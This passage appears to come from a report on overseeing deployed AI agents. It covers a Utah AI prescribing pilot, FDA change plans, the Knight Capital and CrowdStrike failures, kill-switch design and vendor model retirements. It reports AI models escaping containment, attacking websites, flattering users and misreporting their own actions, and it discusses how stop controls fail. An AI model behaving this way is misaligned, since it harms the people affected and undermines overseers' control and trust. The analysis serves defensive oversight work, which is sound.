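The first two stages should therefore reveal common errors, but they will probably miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000. If Nolla later treated 20,000 people, that error would affect about 20 of them.

The real chances are lower, because the table assumes that a reviewer recognises every error. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, both physicians see the same incomplete questionnaire as the AI and may approve the same prescription. All three would then agree, and nobody would count a missed hard stop.

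The 95 percent target is also an imprecise test with so few cases. If physicians must agree with at least 95 of 100 prescriptions, a system with a true agreement rate of 93 percent would pass 29 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 95 percent would fail 38 percent of the time. The state's office refers to evidence from "hundreds of cases", which would make the test more precise, but Nolla's first stage covers only 100 patients.

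Small groups of patients get less protection than the totals suggest. If five of the first 100 patients have dark skin, and the AI misjudges one in five such patients, there is a 33 percent chance that the first stage shows no errors among them.

The third stage is slow to reveal rare errors. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would review a sample of 100. They would need about 3,000 reviews, or 30 months, for a 95 percent chance of seeing an error that affects one patient in 1,000. Utah allows a pilot 12 months and up to two 12-month extensions, so the pilot would be nearly over by then even with both extensions. The rule that a physician reviews every reported side effect is probably more useful than the sample, since a patient whose face is burning is likely to report it.

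### How the drug list limits the harm

Nolla's AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe anything taken by mouth, including isotretinoin, a much stronger acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The system also has to turn away or escalate minors, patients with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

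This list may well protect patients more than the count does. Even if the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, or 300 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. If those prescriptions were for creams, most of the patients would have irritated skin or acne that doesn't improve, but a single wrong prescription of isotretinoin to a pregnant patient could be disastrous. The list limits the damage from the first patient onwards, even from errors that no reviewer recognises.

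The drug list is a permission, like the refund agent's $50 limit. It works best if software enforces it, which is why Utah asks for rules-based safeguards. But a short list of creams doesn't help a patient whose rash isn't acne. A physician looking at the photographs might catch this, which is a good reason to keep some human review even when every available drug is mild.

### Early results from an older pilot

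The closest evidence comes from Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah under an agreement that began in October 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Under Nolla's 95 percent target, Doctronic would have had to stay in its first stage. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review.

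A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong. In *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical licensing board, Utah officials reported that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, that the system tended to be too cautious, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. If two physicians agree on only nine cases in ten, even a good system may be unable to reach a 95 percent target. In Nolla's first stage, two physicians judge every case independently, so the state can compare the AI's agreement rate with theirs.

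Physicians have objected to the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter that 11 of the licensing board's 14 members signed in April. The American College of Physicians argued in its own letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to use independently. That is correct, because physicians and an AI can agree on a bad prescription when they work from the same poor record. This is a reason to add evidence about patient outcomes, which the physicians' reviews can't supply.

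Utah has since tightened Doctronic's terms. Originally, the company could apply to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each would have had 25, and an error affecting 1 percent of one group's prescriptions would have had a 22 percent chance of appearing at least once. With 250 in the group, the chance is 92 percent. The state also corrected Doctronic's drug list while physicians were still reviewing every renewal, removing butalbital, a sedative for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

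### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Utah's public description of Nolla's stages sets patient counts but doesn't tie them to a version of the model. If Nolla switched to a new model after patient 80, the first 80 reviews would be evidence about the old one. Restarting the count after each change would solve this, but the first stage lasts at least four weeks, so a company that changed its model every month might never leave that stage.

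The FDA has a procedure for this problem. A manufacturer normally needs separate authorisation for each significant change to a device, which is a heavy burden for a company that wants to retrain its software several times a year. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that a *predetermined change control plan* can replace those authorisations. The manufacturer submits the plan with its first marketing application, and once the FDA has authorised it, the planned changes don't need further authorisation (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

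A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Take an imaginary device that grades acne from photographs:

1. *The planned changes.* The manufacturer will retrain the software on pictures from new phone cameras. The device's purpose stays the same.
2. *The method.* The manufacturer sets out how it will collect the pictures, retrain the software, test it and release it. The new version must be at most 2 points less accurate than the version the FDA first authorised, on pictures that played no part in the training.
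3. *The impact assessment.* Training on new cameras could make the device worse on dark skin, so the manufacturer will test that separately.

The FDA can question these numbers before the manufacturer has any results to defend. For example, it could ask how many pictures the test will use. If one version is right and the other wrong on 6 percent of pictures, the manufacturer needs about 930 pictures for an 80 percent chance of showing that an equally accurate version is within the 2-point margin. The separate test on dark skin would need about 930 more. Comparing every version with the one first authorised also prevents small losses from adding up, as in Lonkar's rule for agents that rewrite themselves.

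An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the manufacturer used a predetermined plan for later changes.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates to 18 August 2025. An earlier final version came out in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the December version widened the title from machine learning to AI in general but otherwise stayed close to the draft. The guidance is a set of recommendations, and the FDA's explicit legal power to approve predetermined change control plans comes from a law Congress passed in December 2022.

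### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act similarly lets providers make planned changes without a new assessment. Providers of high-risk AI systems must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act's definition of that term excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes are exempt only if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

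The main difference is who examines the plan. In the US, the FDA reviews it. In the EU, an independent body assesses most AI medical devices, but many providers of other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own systems. A company that does its own assessment could include a very wide range of changes in its plan without an outsider objecting beforehand.

This part of the Act doesn't yet apply to medical devices. It is due to apply to high-risk AI in these products in August 2027 under the original timetable, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that until as late as August 2028.

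### Approving the rule in place of each version

One argument for approving a rule is that a regulator can spend weeks on a single plan, whereas a person who has to approve every version faces a workload that encourages approval by habit. The manufacturer also commits to a standard before it has a launch date to meet or a good result to protect. Finally, the manufacturer has less reason to save up improvements for one big application, which would create the large batches that DORA warns about in ordinary software.

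The objection is that a rule covers only the failures its writers thought of. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would probably have passed a plan written a month earlier, since the company had no release test for flattery. The people who talked to that version did notice that something was off. Human reviewers can also miss faults, as they did with the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, but reviewing each version gives someone a chance to notice a fault that no test covers.

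The objection is more serious for some changes than for others. Retraining an image classifier on new photographs can go wrong in fairly few ways, and a manufacturer can test for most of them. Replacing the language model in an agent may alter its response to any message, so nobody could write a convincing impact assessment in advance. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a related criticism of the FDA's approach, arguing that device rules suit products whose performance can be measured on a finite set of tasks, while a generative model might interpret lab results, set doses and counsel patients. The commentary also noted that the FDA had yet to authorise any generative AI model. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's refill programme, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

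A rule that responds to harm, whatever its cause, can partly allow for unforeseen failures. In Utah, for example, any severe adverse event triggers a return to full review. The weakness is that this happens only after a patient has been hurt and somebody has recognised the event.

The shop could use both kinds of approval for its refund agent. The head of customer service could approve a rule that lets any rewording go live if it passes the tests and leaves the agent's permissions and refund policy unchanged. A new model, or a sentence like the one about late parcels, would still need her approval.

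## Stopping a running system: Knight Capital in 2012 and AI agents in 2026

Utah gives Nolla 24 hours to report a severe side effect, a deadline that may be short enough for face creams. But a system that sends thousands of orders a minute can do ruinous damage in under an hour, as the brokerage firm Knight Capital found on 1 August 2012. Knight's software contained no AI, but its failure is unusually well documented, and most of what went wrong could also happen with an AI agent.

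### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split each customer order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

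The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. Knight wrote code for it to replace Power Peg, an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To mark orders for the new programme, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg was also broken by then. It had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

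From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. Knight could learn very little from the early stages of this rollout, because the programme that used the flag didn't start until 1 August.

The first warning came at 8:01 that morning, when another Knight system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

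When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders continuously. SMARS generated about four million trades from 212 customer orders, or roughly 19,000 per order. After 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

### Why the rollback made it worse

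While the orders were going out, Knight's engineers searched for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Withdrawing the newest change is usually a sensible first guess, but here it spread the fault:

1. Orders for the new programme kept arriving with the flag set to "yes".
2. On the seven good servers, the new code had taken "yes" to mean "use the new programme".
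3. Without the new code, "yes" meant "run Power Peg" on those servers too.
4. The next flagged orders therefore set off the same endless stream on servers that had been working properly.

If the flagged orders were spread evenly, the rollback raised the share that went wrong from one in eight to all of them. Knight had restored the old code but not the old meaning of the flag. An operator might similarly restore an agent's old instructions but not its old tools.

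Turning off the flag would have worked, but only someone who had already found the cause would have thought of it. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would also have worked, without any diagnosis. This is the main reason to use a kill switch before attempting a rollback when damage is growing quickly.

### What a cut-off would have done

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the internal account where the unwanted trades collected, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The firm's monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

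Knight's unwanted positions grew at an average rate of

$$\frac{\$3.5\text{ billion}+\$3.15\text{ billion}}{2{,}700\text{ seconds}} \approx \$2.5\text{ million per second}$$

At that rate, an automatic cut-off at $2 million would have triggered in less than a second. A limit that tight might have been unworkable, because the account also held positions from ordinary business. But even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. The loss would then have been about $7 million if it were proportional to the position, and probably less, because a firm can sell a small position without moving the price much.

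The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check could have blocked further child orders once a parent order was complete, while everything else kept running. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

### Damage as rate multiplied by delay

If damage accumulates at a steady rate $r$, the total is

$$H = r\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

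The three times are how long it takes to notice the fault, decide to stop the system and then stop it. At Knight, $r$ averaged about $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, so they noticed the fault quickly. Staff probably spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

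Damage can also build up slowly when nobody detects the fault. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, retells an account of a research system in which two of four agents passed messages back and forth for eleven days. Every health check looked normal, and nobody noticed the loop until someone opened an invoice for $47,000. The loop cost only about $3 a minute, and almost all the delay in stopping it came from the time taken to detect it. A spending ceiling of $500 would have ended it in under three hours.

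Suppose that the shop's refund agent starts losing $20 a minute in undeserved refunds. The table compares five arrangements, with times in minutes.

| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Stop | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check refunds every few hours and need a manager's permission to stop the agent | 120 | 30 | 1 | $3,020 |
| The same, with an instant switch | 120 | 30 | 0 | $3,000 |
| The same as the first, but any team member can stop it | 120 | 2 | 1 | $2,460 |
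| An alarm on total refunds, and any team member can stop it | 5 | 2 | 1 | $160 |
| The alarm stops the agent automatically | 5 | 0 | 1 | $120 |

The instant switch saves $20, while adding an alarm saves $2,300. Removing the person from the decision stops the system two minutes sooner, which saves only another $40 here but would save $20 million at the rate Knight was losing money.

The rate can change, and Knight's engineers increased it with their rollback. A daily spending cap, like the one in the refund agent's rollout plan, protects against both a rising rate and a long delay.

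### The parts of a working kill switch

The operator should set a numerical trigger for the kill switch before anything goes wrong. The shop might choose $300 in refunds within an hour if a busy hour normally brings $150. The refund total should come from the payment records, because a faulty agent may misreport its own actions. Someone must also be responsible for responding. At Knight, nobody was assigned to read the 97 emails, although they arrived in time.

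Whoever responds to a problem needs the authority to stop the agent without first explaining the fault. Engineers want to understand a problem before they act, and the SEC criticised Knight for leaving its technology team to diagnose SMARS while it was still trading. With a written rule such as "if refunds pass $300 in an hour, stop the agent and then investigate", engineers don't have to decide whether to diagnose the fault first. At night, a program can stop the agent automatically.

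The control must also be outside the agent's reach. In Hemingway's first experiment, an agent checks an external yes-or-no setting before each step and stops after 50 steps. The demonstration stores the setting in an environment variable, which a program normally copies when it starts, so changing it from outside wouldn't stop an agent already running. Hemingway suggests a shared database for real use. The sample code also lets the agent continue if the setting is missing, although the post recommends controls that "fail closed", meaning the agent stops when the software can't read the setting.

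Stopping the agent's main program may not be enough, because a second copy or a scheduled job could still be running. The switch should therefore revoke the agent's credentials, the keys that let it use other systems. The shop's payment service would then reject every request made with the agent's key, whatever sent it. Some keys remain valid until they expire, so a key that lasts an hour could add up to 60 minutes to the stopping time, or $1,200 in the example above. The agent also needs its own key, because revoking shared access affects everyone who uses it. Revoking the permissions that Amazon's Kiro shared with an engineer would have locked out the engineer too.

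When a system stops, its half-finished work must be left in a safe state. When SMARS stopped sending orders, Knight still held billions of dollars in positions whose value changed with market prices. The refund agent might stop after marking an order "refunded" but before sending the money. As in a rollback, the shop should freeze queued payments and start any compensating actions. It should also give a clerk a list of the unfinished cases.

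Finally, the operator has to practise. Four drills a year are useful for training people, but they are weak evidence that the software is reliable, since a switch that fails half the time would pass all four about 6 percent of the time. An automated nightly test on a dummy agent would be much better evidence. If it succeeded 300 times in a row, the shop could be fairly confident that the switch fails less than 1 percent of the time.

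Drills can cause accidents as well. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not broadly review its protection against erroneous orders, and SMARS failed ten months later.

### Alerts and stops at OpenAI and Anthropic

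AI companies face the same delays when they train and test models that can use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, describes its new rule. Monitoring software looks for signs such as unauthorised access, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

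This is a good rule because it stops the system when there is uncertainty, whereas Knight's system kept sending orders while people investigated. The rule is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of a model breaking out of its test environment. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed, and people did not end the run for another two and a half hours.

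Detection made up less than a tenth of that delay. If staff had paused the run 30 minutes after the alert, it would have lasted about 45 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the automatic stop had worked. After a stop command, software should therefore check that activity has ended and, if it hasn't within a minute or so, call someone who can use a separate switch.

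OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that before training could resume, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and its testers had to attack the system again. Conditions like these are worth writing down in advance, because every day of a pause adds to the pressure to restart.

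In November, OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the command. That addresses the part that failed in September. But if the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes that the August rule allows, the 35 seconds would be only 1 percent of the delay. The more important change may be that work now stops automatically, without waiting for a decision, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

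Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after its models had behaved dangerously, including by targeting government websites. Removing one kind of access is narrower than stopping the models, and tests that don't need the live internet can continue. Similarly, the refund agent could lose its refund tool but still answer questions about deliveries.

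### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must stop in a safe state, so cutting the power isn't always enough. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk.

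The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date the requirement would take effect for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest. Whether the requirement binds providers today depends on whether that proposal became law before August.

US stockbrokers have had a stricter duty since 2011, when the SEC's market access rule began requiring controls that block orders beyond limits the firm has set in advance. A stop button would not satisfy this rule, because it acts only after somebody has noticed a problem. Knight's staff did eventually stop SMARS, but the firm had no automatic limit on its total exposure. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the failure cost, to settle the first enforcement action under the rule.

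Knight had also reviewed its own compliance and concluded that it met the rule. The firm listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but it didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A company that checks its agents this way could likewise confirm that every existing switch works and overlook an agent that has no switch.

### When software should stop an agent by itself

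An automatic stop saves the time a person would take to decide, but it also acts on false alarms. Suppose that a share $q$ of alarms is real, that damage accumulates at rate $r$, that a person takes time $d$ to decide and always decides correctly, and that an unnecessary stop costs $C$. Waiting for the person costs $qrd$ per alarm on average, and stopping automatically costs $(1-q)C$. The automatic stop is therefore cheaper when

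$$C < \frac{q\,r\,d}{1-q}$$

If one alarm in four is real and the refund agent loses $20 a minute, waiting two minutes for a team member to decide is better than stopping automatically, as long as a false stop costs more than about $13. At night, when nobody may look for eight hours, that threshold rises to $3,200. The shop could sensibly let a person decide during the day and software decide at night. At Knight's rate of loss, an automatic stop would be better than even a two-minute wait unless a false stop cost more than about $7 million.

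A false stop can also harm people outside the company, and the company's own accounts may not show that harm. If Knight had disconnected all its systems, brokers would have had to find another route for a tenth of US share trading. Disconnecting only SMARS would have affected much less, perhaps 1 or 2 percent of trading. Stopping an agent that passes urgent laboratory results to doctors could do more harm than the suspected fault. An operator can reduce that harm by having staff ready to take over, which makes it safer to stop the agent on weak evidence.

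A vendor can also stop a deployer's agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes software that monitors customers' agents for signs that they have misread their instructions, such as moving sensitive data or deleting something. The software can stop a conversation, but it runs alongside the agent and may react after the action is complete. Some ways of connecting to the model get automatic stops, some get only alerts, and one older interface isn't covered. An alert that reports a successful pause confirms only that OpenAI registered the block, so the customer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

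False stops can be disruptive here because OpenAI offers no general way to resume a conversation run through its programming interface after its monitoring has stopped it. Users of OpenAI's own apps can sometimes review the findings and let the agent continue, and OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises them to leave the task stopped if they aren't sure. A shop that uses the programming interface would need a clerk to finish the customer's case. It would also have to keep its software from treating the stop as an ordinary network error and automatically retrying the refund.

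## CrowdStrike in July 2024: a vendor update that skipped customers' staged rollout

A vendor can change its customers' software as well as stop it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike published a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update contained no AI, but it shows how a vendor's change can bypass a deployer's safeguards, because customers who staged their updates got this one anyway.

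### Two update channels

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor.

| | New sensor versions | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The program, including its machine-learning models | Data files that describe suspicious behaviour |
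| CrowdStrike's checks | Automated and manual tests, then use by its own staff, then early adopters | A stress test for each new type of pattern, then an automated validator for each file |
| Customer's choice | Newest version, or one or two versions behind, for any group of machines | No choice of when or where |

A cautious customer could try each new sensor version on 50 office computers and keep its servers two versions behind, but those servers still received every content file as soon as CrowdStrike published it. The company stressed that these files were configuration data, not code, but bad data can also crash a program.

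### Twenty values for 21 fields

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that was almost five months old:

1. In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 added a type of pattern for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The test patterns accepted anything in field 21, so the sensor never had to read it.
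3. CrowdStrike released four patterns of this type in March and April. They worked for the same reason.
4. On 19 July, it released two more, and one of them required a particular value in field 21.
5. The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and passed the file.
6. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed with it.

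A customer's staged rollout of version 7.11 would not have found the defect, because no file yet made the sensor read field 21. The validator did not detect the defect in July because it compared the new file with the written definition, which didn't match the sensor's code. Loading the file on one ordinary Windows machine would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike released the file without this test, based on the March stress test, the earlier successes and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator".

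Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure in November 2025. As paddo recounts, an automatically generated bot-detection file grew too large for the program that read it, and the program crashed. The outage lasted nearly six hours.

### Why withdrawing the file repaired nothing

CrowdStrike published the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that came online after that were safe. Fixing those that had already crashed meant starting each one in Windows' safe mode and deleting the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. At 15 minutes per machine, ten technicians would each need 50 hours to fix 2,000 computers.

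Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* lists airlines, banks, media and healthcare among the sectors affected. About 99 percent of the sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

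If CrowdStrike had used a canary release, sending the file to 1 percent of machines and waiting an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Testing the file on a few hundred of its own machines first would have been better still.

### What CrowdStrike changed

Within eight days, CrowdStrike's engineers had added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list and a build-time check that compares the number of fields with the number of values. New tests put a specific value in every field, and CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern before release. It sends content first to a canary, then to successively larger groups, with bake time between them. Customers can choose where and when they receive it.

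The check inside the sensor is the best protection against this fault, since it works even if every earlier check fails. The canary matters more for faults nobody has thought of. Customers' new control over when they receive updates is useful, but it can't replace CrowdStrike's own canary, because nobody finds the fault if every customer waits for others to go first.

### Model names that change their meaning

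The shop with the refund agent has a similar problem. Even if it reviews every word of the agent's instructions, its vendor can replace the model that processes them.

Some model names always refer to the newest version. According to Google's release notes, "gemini-flash-latest" switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A shop that used this name would have had two new agent versions in four months without approving either, and the first would have run on a model Google still labelled a preview.

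Requesting a fixed version normally prevents this, but not always. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, 56 days later, it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The release notes contain no earlier warning, although Google may have told customers in other ways.

Google will next redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, starting on 15 December after 14 days' notice, according to its notes collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google writes that existing integrations will keep working because both models accept requests in the same format. But Carbon may still make different decisions about refunds. Google warns that Carbon can spend longer on complex tasks, which raises costs and delays replies.

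OpenAI and Anthropic let requests for a retired model fail. For an agent that pays refunds, this is often safer than substituting another model, because the shop notices the failure within minutes and clerks take over. After a substitution, the agent keeps paying refunds, and the shop may not notice the change for weeks. If replies include the name of the model that produced them, the shop's software can compare it with the approved name and disable the refund tool when they differ.

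### When the rollback target retires

Even a vendor that respects fixed names eventually retires its models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company does this to free capacity for new ones. Notice periods vary widely, and they matter because a careful rollout takes time. The trial of the late-parcel sentence took 66 days. The last column of this table shows where a 66-day rollout would stand on the retirement date if the shop began it on the day of the notice.

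| Vendor | Stated minimum notice | Recent example | Shop's rollout on the retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 183 days, ending 11 December 2026 | Finished 117 days earlier |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending 22 January 2027 | Half of conversations still on the old model |
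| Google (Gemini API) | None given in the release notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days, ending 1 December 2026 | 90 percent still on the old model |

These minimums have exceptions. OpenAI can move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and it lists only three months for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, without saying why. Google changed the shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro several times. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer was planning for a shutdown in June 2026 and could find only preview models to move to. In September, Google promised to keep the model "until further notice", then gave that notice 45 days later.

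Model retirement also removes the version a deployer would roll back to. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, GPT-4.1 was the obvious version to restore if something went wrong. OpenAI is shutting down GPT-5 first, and 34 days later it will shut down GPT-4.1. If Nubank still relied on both models, it would lose the one in use and then its fallback.

A forced move therefore requires testing two models, the replacement and a new rollback target. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and recommends Sonnet 5.5 in its place. A team making that move could also test Sonnet 5 as the rollback target, since Anthropic has said it won't retire that model before 30 June 2027. The team should start testing before any retirement notice arrives. Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, and OpenAI's interface has a shutdown date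 field, which the team's software could check every night.

The fallback model also needs regular use, because a shop that first tries it during an emergency might not have access. In September 2026, Google limited its 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. On its cloud platform, Google blocks new access to a model a month before retiring it, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

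Old settings may not carry over either. Many developers lowered a setting called temperature to make a model's answers vary less, but newer Claude models reject any value except the default. A shop that relied on a low temperature for consistent refund decisions would need another way to keep those decisions consistent.

Deployers that buy an agent through an intermediary have even less control. The agent host DigitalOcean warns that it may adjust its notice periods to match those of model vendors such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Buyers of finished products can also get very short notice. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Developers who connected to the model directly kept it. Business customers could use it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

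### Defaults, built-in tools and software that updates itself

A vendor can change an agent without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort. It can also change the default model, as Google did on 12 November 2026 when it made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default for Antigravity, the agent it hosts for developers. A deployer that had never specified a model presumably got a new one.

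The other change was to its built-in tools. A new version of the agent came out on 17 September, and Google scheduled the old one to shut down 18 days later. The new version replaced "write_file", the tool for changing files, with "write_to_file" and "replace_file_content". If a deployer's software held only "write_file" calls for approval, the new version could change files without approval, and no error would appear. It is safer to list the tools that may run freely and hold all other calls for approval.

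Instructions stored with a vendor can disappear too. OpenAI gave 180 days' notice that it would shut down its stored prompts, Agent Builder and evaluation service on 30 November 2026. A deployer that had kept its instructions and tests only there had to move both. The shop should keep its own copies, because without them it can't rebuild an old version or show why somebody approved it.

Some agent software also updates itself. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a command-line tool that checks for updates in the background, at most once a day, during interactive use. If the shop tests on laptops but runs the agent on a server, the two can have different versions, which makes the tests poor evidence of what customers get.

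### What the shop can control

| Vendor's change | What the shop can do beforehand | What it can do if the new version is worse |
|---|---|---|
| A "latest" name moves to a new model | Request an exact version | Request the old version again |
| The vendor redirects a fixed name | Disable refunds if the reply names another model | Use a tested fallback or staff |
| The model retires | Test the replacement and a fallback early | Use the fallback, a second supplier or staff |
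| Hidden instructions or defaults change | Set every available option explicitly; run a fixed set of tests daily | Use a second supplier or staff |
| Software updates itself | Turn off automatic updates and keep a copy of the approved version | Reinstall that copy |

The shop has the least control over hidden instructions. It can't pin text it can't see, and can't restore the vendor's old wording. Daily tests at least help it notice changes sooner. The shop can avoid much of this problem by building the agent directly on a model, with its own instructions and software, but that takes more work.

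A second supplier protects against a change that affects all of the first supplier's models. This works only if the shop has already adapted the agent to the second supplier's model, since instructions that suit one model can fail on another, as Nubank's did. The shop could send 5 percent of its 1,000 daily conversations to the second supplier. After 60 days, that would be 3,000 conversations, which would probably be enough to reveal any fault that affects at least one in 1,000. The shop would also have to maintain a second set of instructions and keep track of when the second supplier retires its models.

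For a small shop, staff may be the cheaper fallback. If a conversation takes a clerk six minutes, handling all 1,000 would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time clerks. The 40 late-parcel refunds would take only four hours. The shop could therefore let the agent keep answering questions and have clerks decide those refunds until the new model is properly tested.

A large deployer may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown, since OpenAI says some developers can buy dedicated capacity for this. The shop could also run a model that anyone can download. No vendor could withdraw that model, but the shop would have to maintain the servers and find security problems itself.

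### The cost of delaying security fixes

Delaying updates also leaves known weaknesses open for longer. CrowdStrike (2024) defends frequent content updates because security products have to adapt quickly to new threats. A customer that held back detection files for a month would lack the detections added during that month. Similarly, a company that pinned an old version of Anthropic's agent software in April 2026 to avoid unexpected changes would have missed the fix for commands that escaped their sandbox.

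How long to wait depends on how quickly a fault in the update would show up and how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose an unfixed weakness gives thieves a 0.1 percent chance per day of stealing $1 million, an expected loss of $1,000 a day. Suppose also that one update in 500 is faulty and would cost $500,000 if every machine installed it at once, an expected loss of $1,000 per update.

- Waiting an hour costs about $42 and would catch a fault that crashes machines straight away, like CrowdStrike's.
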